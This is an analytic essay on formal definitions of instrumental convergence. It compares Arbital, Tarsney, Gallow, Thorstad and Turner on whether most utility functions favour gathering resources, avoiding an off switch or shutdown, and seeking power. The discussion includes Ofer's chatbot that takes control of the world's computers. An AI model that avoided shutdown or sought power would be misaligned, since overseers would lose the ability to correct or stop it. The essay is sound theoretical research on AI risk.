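If we know an agent's utility function, we can work out which options have zero shortfall and so predict its choice. A universality claim is a prediction about many agents with different utility functions. Anyone who makes such a claim has to specify the class of utility functions, the weighting over that class, the situations, the agents' decision rule, the predicted behaviour, and the strength of the claim ("all", "most" or "more likely than not"). Published definitions often omit one or more of these.

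### The six blanks

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the class, $\mu$ a weighting with total weight 1, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of situations. Let $d(u,s)$ be the policy that an agent with utility function $u$ follows in situation $s$, and let $X_s$ contain the policies that count as the predicted behaviour there. If $\theta$ is the strength, the claim is that

$$\mu\{u \in \mathcal{U} : d(u,s) \in X_s\} \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S}$$

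"Most" might mean $\theta = 0.9$, and "more likely than not" means that the share exceeds one half. A claim about all utility functions needs no weighting, because a single exception refutes it.

We can fill in every blank for the workshop. The class contains all assignments of utilities between 0 and 1 to paperclips, diamonds and a wreck, and the weighting comes from drawing each utility independently and uniformly. The only situation is the original tree, the agents maximise expected utility, and the behaviour is connecting the power. One sixth of the agents rank the wreck first and diamonds last, and they all build at once. Another sixth rank the wreck first and paperclips last. They build at once if the utility of diamonds is less than 3/8 of the way up from paperclips to the wreck, which is true of 3/8 of them. All the other agents connect the power, so the strength, meaning the share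 that connects, is 1 − 1/6 − 1/16, or about 77%.

The share of agents that connect the power depends on how we weight the agents. Suppose all six rankings are still equally likely. If the middle outcome is nearly always almost as bad as the worst, the share falls to about 67%. If it is nearly always almost as good as the best, the share rises to about 83%. If we instead give nearly all the weight to agents that rank the wreck first and diamonds last, the share falls close to zero.

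The order of "every situation" and "most utility functions" also matters. Suppose there are ten situations and ten equally weighted utility functions, each belonging to a different agent, and a different agent declines to gather resources in each situation. In each situation, 90% of the agents gather resources, but no agent does so in all ten. The formula above is true here with $\theta = 0.9$, but it does not imply that most agents always gather resources.

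### Arbital's count of programs

Arbital's definition, under the heading "Semiformalization", divides the available policies into a set $X$ and its complement, not-$X$, and requires a simple way to tell whether a policy is in $X$. A utility function takes a description of an outcome, in some chosen language, and returns a rational number. Rational values are used because a program can always tell whether two rationals are equal, which it can't always do for computable real numbers.

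The utility functions must also be tractable. A program must be able to evaluate them in a realistic time. The functions and the links between policies and outcomes must together be regular enough to make searching for good policies feasible with a realistic amount of computing power. This last requirement mixes two of the blanks, because whether a search is feasible depends on the agent's situation as well as its goal.

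To define the class, we choose a simple programming language, such as that of Turing machines or a stripped-down version of Python, and write its programs as strings of bits. We then take all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and filter them for "boundedness and tractability", where the bound is presumably on running time. The upper limit makes the set finite, so we can weight every program equally, although nearly all of them are close to the maximum length. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of ordinary text. A goal like "make paperclips" fits easily if the language that describes outcomes has a word for paperclips, but probably doesn't fit if that language lists the positions of atoms.

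Finally, Arbital defines $X$ as convergent if, given our beliefs about the universe, "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" at least 90% of these utility functions have their best findable policies in $X$. It calls the 90% threshold arbitrary. The word "findable" matters for the decision rule because an agent that can't search well may miss the policy that would bring it into line with the others, and Arbital expects convergence to increase with ability. For example, two strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones with different quirks.

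Arbital describes a convergence claim as being about "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization". An agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors won't use superconductors, however useful they are to other agents. An agent also won't gather more than it needs if its task takes limited effort in a limited region and its utility function penalises side effects. Arbital expects that most utility functions written in a simple language would lack this combination of properties, but gives no count. The claim also concerns the most likely states of the real world, so a contrived situation in which gathering resources backfires doesn't refute it.

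A single exception, such as the agent that wants a wreck, therefore doesn't refute Arbital's claim. A critic would have to show that exceptions make up more than a tenth of the set. But nobody could prove the claim as it stands either, because it depends on the impressions of the person making it. To get a theorem, we would have to replace the beliefs about the universe with an explicit model, and count cases instead of relying on an impression of 90%.

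### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney leaves less to judgement. He assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes, and a utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. He admits every probability distribution over these functions that meets three conditions, rather than choosing one weighting. The conditions are meant to express complete ignorance of what the agent wants.

The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities among the outcomes gives an assignment exactly as likely as the original. In the workshop, an agent that assigns 1 to paperclips, 0.4 to diamonds and 0 to a wreck is as likely as one that assigns 1 to a wreck, 0.4 to paperclips and 0 to diamonds. The justification is that someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another. Anyone who knows that its designers wanted paperclips can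 reasonably expect it to favour them, and Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real systems are random.

It must also be regular, which means that it gives positive probability to every region of positive volume in the cube of utility functions. The thought is that we can't rule anything out when we are ignorant. Lastly, it must be almost surely non-uniform, meaning that it gives probability zero to the set of functions that assign every outcome the same utility. This condition rests less on ignorance than on what it is to be an agent, since a system indifferent to everything has no final goals.

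Tarsney deliberately assumes nothing else. In particular, he doesn't assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed, because ignorance alone wouldn't justify that.

No distribution confined to the computable utility functions is regular. These functions have zero total volume, so the non-computable functions account for the cube's full volume, and a regular distribution must give them positive probability. A distribution confined to the computable functions can still give positive probability to every small ball around a point of the cube, because every such ball contains computable points. Tarsney's proof that random agents favour larger option sets requires only this weaker condition.

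A random agent maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function, and if two options tie it picks between them with equal probability. It is also certain that its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximising. Now take some relation that ranks the positions an agent can reach, such as "offers more options than", and give the agent a choice between two positions that the relation ranks. Let $p$ be the probability that it chooses the higher-ranked one. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

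- weak: $p \ge 1/2$;
- strict: $p > 1/2$;
- absolute: $p = 1$.

The inequality must hold in every such choice and for every distribution that meets the three conditions. In the workshop, symmetry alone guarantees that the share that connects the power is between two thirds and five sixths. A relation whose only comparison ranked connecting above building would be strictly but not absolutely convergent.

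Strict convergence can be a very small effect, and it may depend on how agents break ties. Suppose position A offers nine outcomes, position B offers the same nine plus one more, and no agent values two outcomes equally. One agent in ten likes the new outcome best and chooses B. The other nine are indifferent between the positions. If they toss a coin, 55% of all agents choose B. If they stay with A when they would gain nothing by moving, only 10% choose B.

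Tarsney doesn't say how far above one half the probability is, because that would require a more specific distribution. He adds that the exact figure may matter little to someone worried about catastrophe, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming enough. That is true for decisions about risk, but a claim about slightly more than half of agents is still not a claim about "most" of them.

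The restriction to two options also matters, because comparing acts only in pairs can miss differences in how often each is chosen from a larger menu. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers menus of $n$ acts and looks for acts that a random agent chooses with probability greater than $1/n$. Its conditions on the distribution differ from Tarsney's. The utility of every outcome is distributed symmetrically around the same mean, and the utilities of different outcomes are independent. In one of Gallow's illustrations, an agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, yet in any pair of them, each act is equally likely to be the better one. An act with very uncertain results averages the utilities of many outcomes, so its expected utility is seldom extreme. An act with a more predictable result is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

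A probability can exceed $1/n$ and still be small when $n$ is large. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, as Gallow points out, but they are not likely to pick either.

### What Thorstad's three claims require

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first, Goal Realization, states that having certain things would help with a wide range of goals. It requires no decision rule and predicts no behaviour. The second, Goal Pursuit, states that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things, so it must specify both a decision rule and the behaviour it predicts. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which states that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. It differs from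 Goal Pursuit in the behaviour it predicts. For example, Thorstad is happy to be paid every month, but very few people seek control of the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

This distinction is easy to miss. Thorstad notes that Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo writing with Bales all state instrumental convergence as Goal Realization. Gallow warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the same distinction, because it can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to give up what it must to get it.

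One reply is that resources would cost a superintelligent agent much less. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer doesn't apply if costs are amounts of time or energy, which can fall for any agent that becomes more capable. But the reply still has a weakness, because a more capable agent can also do more with the alternatives, so its opportunity cost of gathering resources may rise along with the benefit.

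The formal definitions in Arbital, Tarsney and Gallow all concern what agents choose after comparing the alternatives, so they are versions of Goal Pursuit, but only if "a wide range of agents" means a large share of utility functions. Arbital states explicitly that its claim describes the space of possible designs and doesn't predict what any laboratory will build.

None of them states Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Arbital's definition would yield it if $X$ contained only policies that disempower humanity, but that claim would be much harder to support than one about gathering resources. Tarsney's definitions don't address whether anyone loses power. He imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are meek enough to go along with any suggestion. Each of them could bring about any order, so each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have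 it. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

| | Arbital | Tarsney | Gallow | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Tractable utility functions with programs of 20 to 1,000 bits | All functions from a finite set of outcomes to [0, 1] | All real-valued functions on a finite set of outcomes | "A wide range" of goals or agents |
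| Weighting | Not stated; apparently an equal count | Every symmetric, regular, almost surely non-uniform distribution | Every distribution with equal means, symmetry about the mean and independence | Not stated |
| Situations | The real world, as we believe it to be | Choices between two positions that a given relation ranks | Any decision one specifies | "A wide range" for Goal Realization; not stated for the other two |
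| Decision rule | Best findable policy | Highest expected utility, ties broken at random | Highest expected utility | None for Goal Realization; intelligent pursuit of goals for the other two |
| Behaviour | Following a policy in $X$ | Choosing the higher-ranked position | Choosing a given act out of $n$ | None; pursuing a thing; pursuing it to a catastrophic degree |
| Strength | At least 90% | At least 1/2, more than 1/2, or 1 | More than $1/n$ | "Likely" |
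| Which of Thorstad's claims it states | Goal Pursuit | Goal Pursuit, for pairs of options | Goal Pursuit, in a weak form | All three, informally |

### Behaviour that is useful by definition

A claim can fill in all six blanks and still be empty. If "gathering power" means "doing whatever best serves one's goals", then every expected utility maximiser gathers power, and we learn nothing about what any of them will do. Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. Such an ability is always worth having, but only in the sense that free birthday candles or a free ability to dance the Macarena are worth having, and that doesn't show that superintelligent machines will seek any of these things. We also couldn't recognise this kind of power without knowing the agent's ends, because it depends on them.

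Tarsney quotes the complaint and replies that his own definitions of power don't refer to the agent's ends. They compare option sets, which are the same whatever the agent wants. He concedes that his simplest results are elementary but gives two reasons to care about them.

The results also concern what agents will give up. If one position extends another's option set in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will run some small risk to reach it. Suppose that, starting from any lottery in the smaller set, we can move a probability of $\delta$ from any outcome to any other and stay within the larger set. Then every agent values the larger set more by at least $\delta$ times the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. Failing leaves the agent worse off than reaching the larger set by at most that whole difference, so it accepts any risk of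 failure below $\delta$. Most agents would risk nothing for birthday candles, so this willingness to take risks distinguishes general-purpose power from them.

Tarsney's other reason is that his definitions cover some of the goals on the usual lists. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers every option that destruction does, and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that the case for money or energy is weaker, since it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that they help with every possible end.

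The reply defeats the charge of tautology, because whether survival or money enlarges an option set is an empirical question, and the answer could be no. But Tarsney also concedes that nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities and opens others, so his simplest definitions rarely rank an agent's actual options. In all other cases we have to weigh opportunity costs again, as Gallow demands. Gallow accepts that "having more options" is not useful by definition. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and an agent with more options than its neighbours may provoke their resentment.

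### Behaviour that is too narrow, and weightings left unstated

The opposite mistake is to choose an $X$ so specific that a better policy lies outside it. In an Arbital example, we find superconducting cables on a distant planet and infer that intelligent aliens built them, whatever those aliens were making. But superconductors may not be the best way to carry energy, so "transport energy efficiently" is a safer choice of $X$ than "use superconducting cables". The safer choice becomes empty if "efficiently" just means "in the way that best serves the goal", so we need a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on the goal, such as the energy lost per kilometre.

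To show that $X$ is broad enough, we have to rule out every policy outside it. Arbital suggests a way to do this for energy. Suppose that for every plan that leaves some energy unused, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Then no plan that leaves energy unused can be best. (Arbital states the condition for all plans, but a plan that already uses all the energy can't use another joule.) An agent that wants a button to stay pressed might meet this condition, because the energy of one more star could raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent whose goal takes exactly 40 units of energy does not meet it. The argument therefore establishes convergence only for the utility functions that satisfy the condition, and we still need a weighting to know whether they are most of the class.

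Arbital's entry never quite specified a measure over utility functions. An earlier draft, which survives in the revision history on LessWrong, drew the player's utility function from "some measure over a computational language" without specifying which. The choice of measure can determine which option most agents prefer, as Tarsney's contrast between agents that are easy and hard to please shows. Suppose there are three outcomes and two options. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that gives two outcomes utility 1 and the third 0 is easy to please. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 4/5 by raising a good one. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and the others 0 is hard to please.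 It gets 1/2 by ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 by raising the good one.

Symmetry allows both kinds of agent, since we may be equally ignorant of which outcomes they like. Nearly all agents rule something out if nearly all the weight is on those that are easy to please, and nearly all choose the alternative if it is on those that are hard to please. When utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent rules out its worst outcome if the middle one is more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best, which is true for two thirds of agents.

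## Choosing what the utility functions rank

A claim about "all" or "most" utility functions also depends on what those functions rank. They can rank final states, histories of states, or histories that include the agent's own actions, and each choice gives a different class of utility functions for the same environment. The proportion of agents that avoid the off switch may be nearly all under one choice and only half under another.

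### Three steps and an off switch

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, A or B, at each of three steps. If it presses A first, the machine the buttons control permanently loses power. The agent's software still records a press at steps two and three, but those presses do nothing. If it presses B first, the machine keeps running.

There are eight sequences of presses, four beginning with A and four with B. If we treat each sequence as a separate outcome and draw the eight utilities independently from one continuous distribution, each sequence is equally likely to be the best, so A is the best first press for half of all agents. This holds even though A cuts the power, because nothing in the utility functions connects the four sequences that begin with A.

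If the utility functions rank only what happens to the machine, the four sequences beginning with A count as one outcome, because they all leave it dark and idle. The four beginning with B still lead to four different outcomes. The best of these five outcomes follows B with probability 4/5.

If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the opportunity cost of pressing A averages 4/5 in both calculations, because that is the average value of the best outcome after B. The value of A averages 4/5 when the agent can choose among four sequences, but only 1/2 when all four count as the same outcome. The expected shortfall of A therefore rises from 0.09 to 0.33.

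### Turner's webcam

Turner made this comparison on a much larger scale. His agent watches a black-and-white picture through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees.

With a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, an agent that flips pixel 2 first can still bring about $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ different histories of observations. An agent that flips pixel 1 first can bring about only one. If we draw utilities for observation histories independently, pixel 1 is the better choice with a probability of about one in $10^{196}$. (Turner obtains the same fraction without random draws, by relabelling the outcomes of any given utility function.)

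For a picture of 2 by 2 pixels, the three kinds of outcome give these results:

| What the utility functions rank | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Chance that pixel 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | 1/2 |
| Histories of observations | 1 | $4^{49}$ | All but about 3 in $10^{30}$ |
| Final pictures | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |

In the last row, the final picture lasts forever and the agent maximises its average reward, so only that picture matters. Turner counts 16 possible final pictures and gets 16/17. But an agent that must flip exactly one pixel at every step can reach only half of them, because the number of flips determines whether the number of black pixels ends up odd or even.

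While the agent is alive, its observations reveal its actions, since each picture differs from the last by a single pixel. The first two rows therefore differ only in how they count a dead agent's futures. A dead agent's actions have no effect, so all $4^{49}$ of its action sequences yield the same sequence of pictures.

Turner points out that we can turn a utility function over action histories into one over observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation. If the webcam also showed the agent's keyboard, the chance that pixel 2 is better would drop from near certainty to one half, although pixel 1 would be just as deadly. Much the same happens if the agent observes the complete state of a world with reversible dynamics, because different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state. Turner's argument for the first row covers deterministic environments.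 He expects no interesting convergence in stochastic environments either, but says this depends on the details.

Scoring states at random can produce recognisable strategy in a real game. Beal and Smith found that a chess program that scored positions at random played better when it searched more moves ahead. Deeper searches favoured moves that gave its pieces more mobility, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme score. Mobility is usually an advantage in chess, so favouring it improved the program's play.

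### A utility function for any policy

When outcomes include the agent's actions, a short construction refutes any informative claim about every computable utility function. Write a history as $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots a_T o_T$, where the $a_t$ are actions and the $o_t$ observations, and let $h_{<t}$ be the part before step $t$. Take any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, meaning a program that reads $h_{<t}$ and returns one action. Define

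$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}) \text{ for every } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function is computable because a program can evaluate it by running $\pi$ on each of the $T$ prefixes of the history and comparing the outputs with the recorded actions.

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, and no policy can get more. A policy that departs from $\pi$ with probability $q$ has an expected utility of $1-q$, a shortfall of $q$. So $\pi$ is optimal, and every other optimal policy differs from it only in situations that never arise.

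Suppose we claim that the best policies for every computable utility function belong to some class $X$, such as the policies that gather resources. If some computable policy $\pi$ lies outside $X$, then $u_\pi$ is a counterexample. The claim can therefore hold only if $X$ contains every computable policy, in which case it rules out no computable policy.

The workshop agent that values only a wreck is a counterexample only in some environments, but the policy-matching function $u_\pi$ is a counterexample in all of them, even those where gathering resources is free and makes every physical result easier to achieve. It is also a stronger counterexample than an agent that is indifferent to everything. Every policy is optimal for an indifferent agent, including those that gather resources, so the claim that some optimal policy gathers resources would still hold. If $\pi$ never gathers resources,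 $u_\pi$ refutes that claim too.

With no last step, $u_\pi$ is no longer computable, because a program can check only finitely many actions and so can't rule out a later mismatch. We can make it computable again by setting the utility to $1 - 2^{-t}$ if the first mismatch is at step $t$, and to 1 if there is none. Checking the first $k$ actions then determines the utility to within $2^{-k}$, and $\pi$ is still optimal.

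### Whether such functions should count

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave a similar example, a utility function that is 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did and 0 otherwise. Humanity maximises this function perfectly by definition, but he didn't think it was a good way to specify what people are like. It also constrains behaviour less than $u_\pi$ does. Once anything happens differently, every policy gets 0, so no action is better than any other, whereas under $u_\pi$ the best action is still whatever $\pi$ would do next.

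One could dismiss all such functions as a trick, since we would have to know an agent's policy already to attribute $u_\pi$ to it, and so would learn nothing about the agent by doing so. Turner and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed online the related question of which class of goals a theory of convergence should cover.

Turner conceded that arbitrary utility functions over the history of a universe can make any policy optimal, and he suspected that drawing them uniformly would produce no convergence. His claim was about reward functions, which have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes. The same mechanism can often earn them repeatedly, which gives the agent a reason to protect both itself and the mechanism. On this view, functions like $u_\pi$ exist but are not the kind of goal designers would specify.

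Ngo replied that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. He agreed that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But he thought a neural network that starts from random settings would probably get stuck early and never form anything we would call a goal. He also imagined that networks might readily learn to be deontological agents, which follow rules about how to act, and seldom learn to choose actions for their results. Deontological agents could do well on almost any reward function without seeking resources or power.

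Turner first answered that optimal policies are a simplified case to understand before adding realistic detail. Ngo thought the simplification was more likely to mislead, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would require unlimited computation. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that he had made his own work much less useful by not listening.

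Rules about actions, such as the rule "never tell a lie" that one of Ngo's deontological agents might follow, are easy to write as utility functions over action histories and often impossible to write as functions of the final state. Another example, from the discussion of Turner's results, assigns utility 0 to any history in which the agent disables its off switch, and assigns every other history a positive utility that depends only on the last state. An agent with this utility function still cares about results, and may still gather resources, but it does not disable the switch. If the last state contains no trace of who disabled the switch, no function of that state can express the same preference.

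We therefore can't exclude action histories on the ground that only trivial functions depend on them. We can still prove theorems about utility functions that ignore actions, as long as we state this restriction in the definition of the class. Such theorems don't cover agents that care about how they achieve their results, and some designers may want to build those agents. Whether trained systems have goals of this kind is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by showing that $u_\pi$ exists.

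### Dreamland

Even if utilities depend only on states, we still have to decide how finely to divide the states. Thorstad shows why this matters with an environment adapted from one that Turner and his co-authors used. The agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down. Each room has several states the agent can move between, but shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave. A relabelling theorem implies that for most reward functions, entering either room is at least as good as shutting down.

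Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which every state is one step from every other. The agent can't leave Dreamland once it enters, and each state there is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything either room offers, so the same theorem now favours Dreamland.

The effect can be strong. Suppose an agent can reach four outcomes if it stays active and one if it shuts down, and we draw each outcome's utility independently from the same continuous distribution. Shutting down is then best with probability 1/5. If we replace the off state with a dreamland where the agent can choose any of 16 dreams, 16 of the 20 outcomes are in dreamland, so entering it is best with probability 4/5.

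The words "can choose" are essential because if chance picks the dream, Dreamland's value is the average of 16 utilities. If utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that this average exceeds the highest utility among the four active outcomes is only about 7%. Dividing an off state into a million microscopic arrangements therefore doesn't make it more attractive if the agent can't control which arrangement occurs.

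Thorstad presents the defender of convergence with a dilemma. If the defender accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, the danger is easy to avoid, because we could tell artificial agents about Dreamland. The defender can instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the method of counting states. If an agent would treat a large network of dreams much like a single off state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of how likely the agent is to choose it.

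The first option solves less than it seems to. Suppose an agent that stays active can also build a private Dreamland with 16 dreams. If we count these dreams as new outcomes, the agent has 20 outcomes outside the original Dreamland and 16 inside, so staying out is best with probability 20/36, or 56%. If we treat each private dream and its original as the same outcome, staying active offers everything that Dreamland does and more, so staying active has zero shortfall for every agent. Dreamland attracts most agents only if it offers more than they could bring about elsewhere, which would be hard to arrange for an agent that could reshape much of the world.

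### Whether the agent's design settles the division

The seemingly neutral division that physics provides, in which two outcomes differ whenever any particle is in a different place, is so fine that it may preserve a record of everything the agent did. One of Turner's critics, who writes as Ofer, gives the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The student's choices then form a tree with equally many branches at every point, and no position offers more options than another.

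Turner answers in *MDPs are not subjective* that the division depends on how engineers build the agent. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Engineers building a learning system choose how to encode its observations and actions. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these encodings and the environment's behaviour together determine the MDP.

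His example is the video game Pac-Man, where hitting a ghost leads to a "game over" screen that never changes. If the agent gives future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost. Most would favour running into it if the screen were encoded as 5 googolplex different states, but Turner argues that this claim about the encoding is testable and false. The system receives one screen, so nobody can give it a reward function that distinguishes 5 googolplex versions of it.

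A longer debate followed when Turner published the same argument as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A commenter, Adam, objected that the subjective decision was now the choice of encoding. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then offer no more options than meeting it. Adam thought practical needs would rule out the extremes, because engineers want enough states for good performance but few enough to keep the model simple. Turner answered that there need not be one correct encoding. To predict how an agent will behave, we consider the encodings its builders might use and work out what the theory implies for each.

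This is a good answer for a particular machine with a known encoding. It doesn't settle the division for a claim about all computable utility functions, because that class doesn't specify a machine. We would have to choose a language for describing outcomes, and that choice could merge or separate the dreams. The answer doesn't remove Thorstad's dilemma either, because Dreamland is a real change to the environment, whereas the googolplex objection only redescribes the same game. If an engineer built a Dreamland and encoded each dream as a separate state, Turner's method would predict that most reward functions favour entering it.

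Even for a particular machine, the encoding determines only which reward functions its designers can write, and a trained system may pursue something other than its reward. In a note added in 2023 to his work on observation histories, Turner wrote that reward functions are not goals and called the results practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe.

In the same debate, Ofer and Turner also disagreed about a chatbot whose messages appear by magic in a world full of people. Ofer supposed that the state records the position of every atom and that different messages always lead to different states. Turner concluded that there was no convergence, however complicated the world, because nothing that happened there could limit which messages the chatbot could write. Ofer replied that a chatbot rewarded for a customer's payments might still do best by writing a message that gave it control of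 the world's computers. These claims are compatible, because Turner's is about the share of all reward functions that favour some kind of message, while Ofer's is about one reward function that a company might actually use.

### Valuing similar outcomes similarly

The other reply to Dreamland is that agents would value the dreams alike. Suppose we draw the utility $b$ of the worst dream uniformly between 0 and 1, as we do for each of the four active outcomes, and no dream is more than 0.1 better than the worst. The agent then prefers Dreamland only if all four active outcomes are worth less than $b + 0.1$. Averaging over $b$ gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the agent prefers Dreamland, however many dreams there are. As the differences between dreams shrink to zero, this probability approaches the original 1/5.

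This reply works, but it applies to the active outcomes too. If the agent cares almost as little about the differences between those four, they also count as roughly one outcome, and staying active is best with a probability of only about one half. So the probability depends on how many outcomes on each side the agent values differently, and a diagram of the environment doesn't show this.

The reply also conflicts with Tarsney's symmetry condition. If the dreams always have nearly equal utilities and the active outcomes don't, swapping a dream's utility with an active outcome's usually turns a likely utility function into an unlikely one. We can restore symmetry by merging the dreams into one outcome, but then the 4/5 in favour of staying active comes from our own choice of how to divide the possibilities into outcomes.

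Thorstad is therefore right that counting states is not enough, but a defender of convergence can still argue for a particular division. They could argue that an active agent can affect many more of the things that goals are likely to be about, such as where matter is and what people do, while the dreams differ only inside one computer. That is plausible for a paperclip maximiser, which has no use for any dream, but much less plausible for an agent whose goals concern its own computations, since Dreamland may contain more differences that matter to it than the outside world does.

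## Making sure expected utilities and best policies exist

If a utility function has no best policy, then "all its best policies gather resources" and "none of its best policies gather resources" are both vacuously true, so neither predicts anything. A utility function can lack a best policy because the policies have no expected utilities to compare, or because each policy has one but some other policy always does better.

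### Sums with no value

In the workshop, expected utility is a sum of three terms. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum may not have a finite value. For example, if a machine makes $2^n$ paperclips with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, then each term of the sum is 1 and the expected utility is infinite. A machine that always makes twice as many is better for this agent, but its expected utility is also infinite. If every odd $n$ brings a loss of $2^n$ paperclips instead of a gain, the terms alternate between −1 and 1, and the sum has no value.

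Such machines may sound too contrived to matter. But Peter de Blanc, then at Temple University, proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that an agent with a sufficiently open mind can't ignore them. In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has seen the outputs for finitely many inputs and is considering a new input. The theorem makes two assumptions:

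1. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen, and some computable function of the programs gives a positive lower bound on these probabilities. (Weights of $2^{-\ell}$ for programs of length $\ell$ meet this condition.)
2. The agent's utility function on outputs is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility function meets this condition.

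Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of the new input doesn't converge, whichever new input the agent considers.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. We number all the programs and let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ gives on the new input, ignoring programs that don't halt on it. No computable function $F$ can be at least as large as $B$ everywhere. If one were, we could write a program that works out its own number $p$ and returns $F(p) + 1$. $B(p)$ is at least as large as the output of program $p$, so $B(p)$ would exceed $F(p)$. If $B$ exceeded $F$ at only finitely many $n$, adding a large enough constant to $F$ would give a computable function at least as large as $B$ everywhere, which we have just ruled out. So $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

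Next, we turn each program that returns a number $m$ into an environment that fits the data and gives the new input an output whose utility is at least $m$ in absolute value. A program can find such an output by searching, because utility is unbounded. Since this conversion is computable, there is a computable function $q$ such that each environment built from the first $n$ programs has probability at least $1/q(n)$. Whenever $B(n)$ exceeds $q(n)$, one of these environments adds a term with absolute value greater than 1 to the sum. This happens for infinitely many different environments, so the terms don't shrink to zero and the sum can't converge.

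A 100-bit program, for example, may have a weight of only $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, but it can return a tower of exponentials too large for this weight to offset. Making utility grow slowly doesn't help. If utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips, the search continues until it reaches a large enough number.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility function ranks infinite sequences of perceptions. If the function is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower bound, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The theorem still applies after any finite number of observations. If every policy has infinite expected utility, all of them tie for best, as they do for an agent that is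 indifferent to everything.

### What a bound does

De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could rule out some computable environments. Its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, in which case his theorem doesn't apply, although a similar one might. It could also have a utility function that no program computes, but that doesn't help with a claim about computable utility functions. He suggests that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. If utilities always lie between $-M$ and $M$, the terms can't add up to more than $M$ in absolute value, because the probabilities sum to 1.

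This excludes "the number of paperclips" but not "the number of paperclips, up to a million". It also allows $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ paperclips, which ranks outcomes as the unbounded function does but ranks lotteries differently. Given a choice between five paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of a thousand, an agent with utility $n$ values the options at 5 and 10, so it takes the gamble. An agent with utility $n/(n+1)$ values them at about 0.83 and 0.01, so it takes the five. We therefore can't extend a theorem about bounded utility functions to an unbounded one by transforming it into a bounded one, because the transformation can change the agent's preferences over lotteries.

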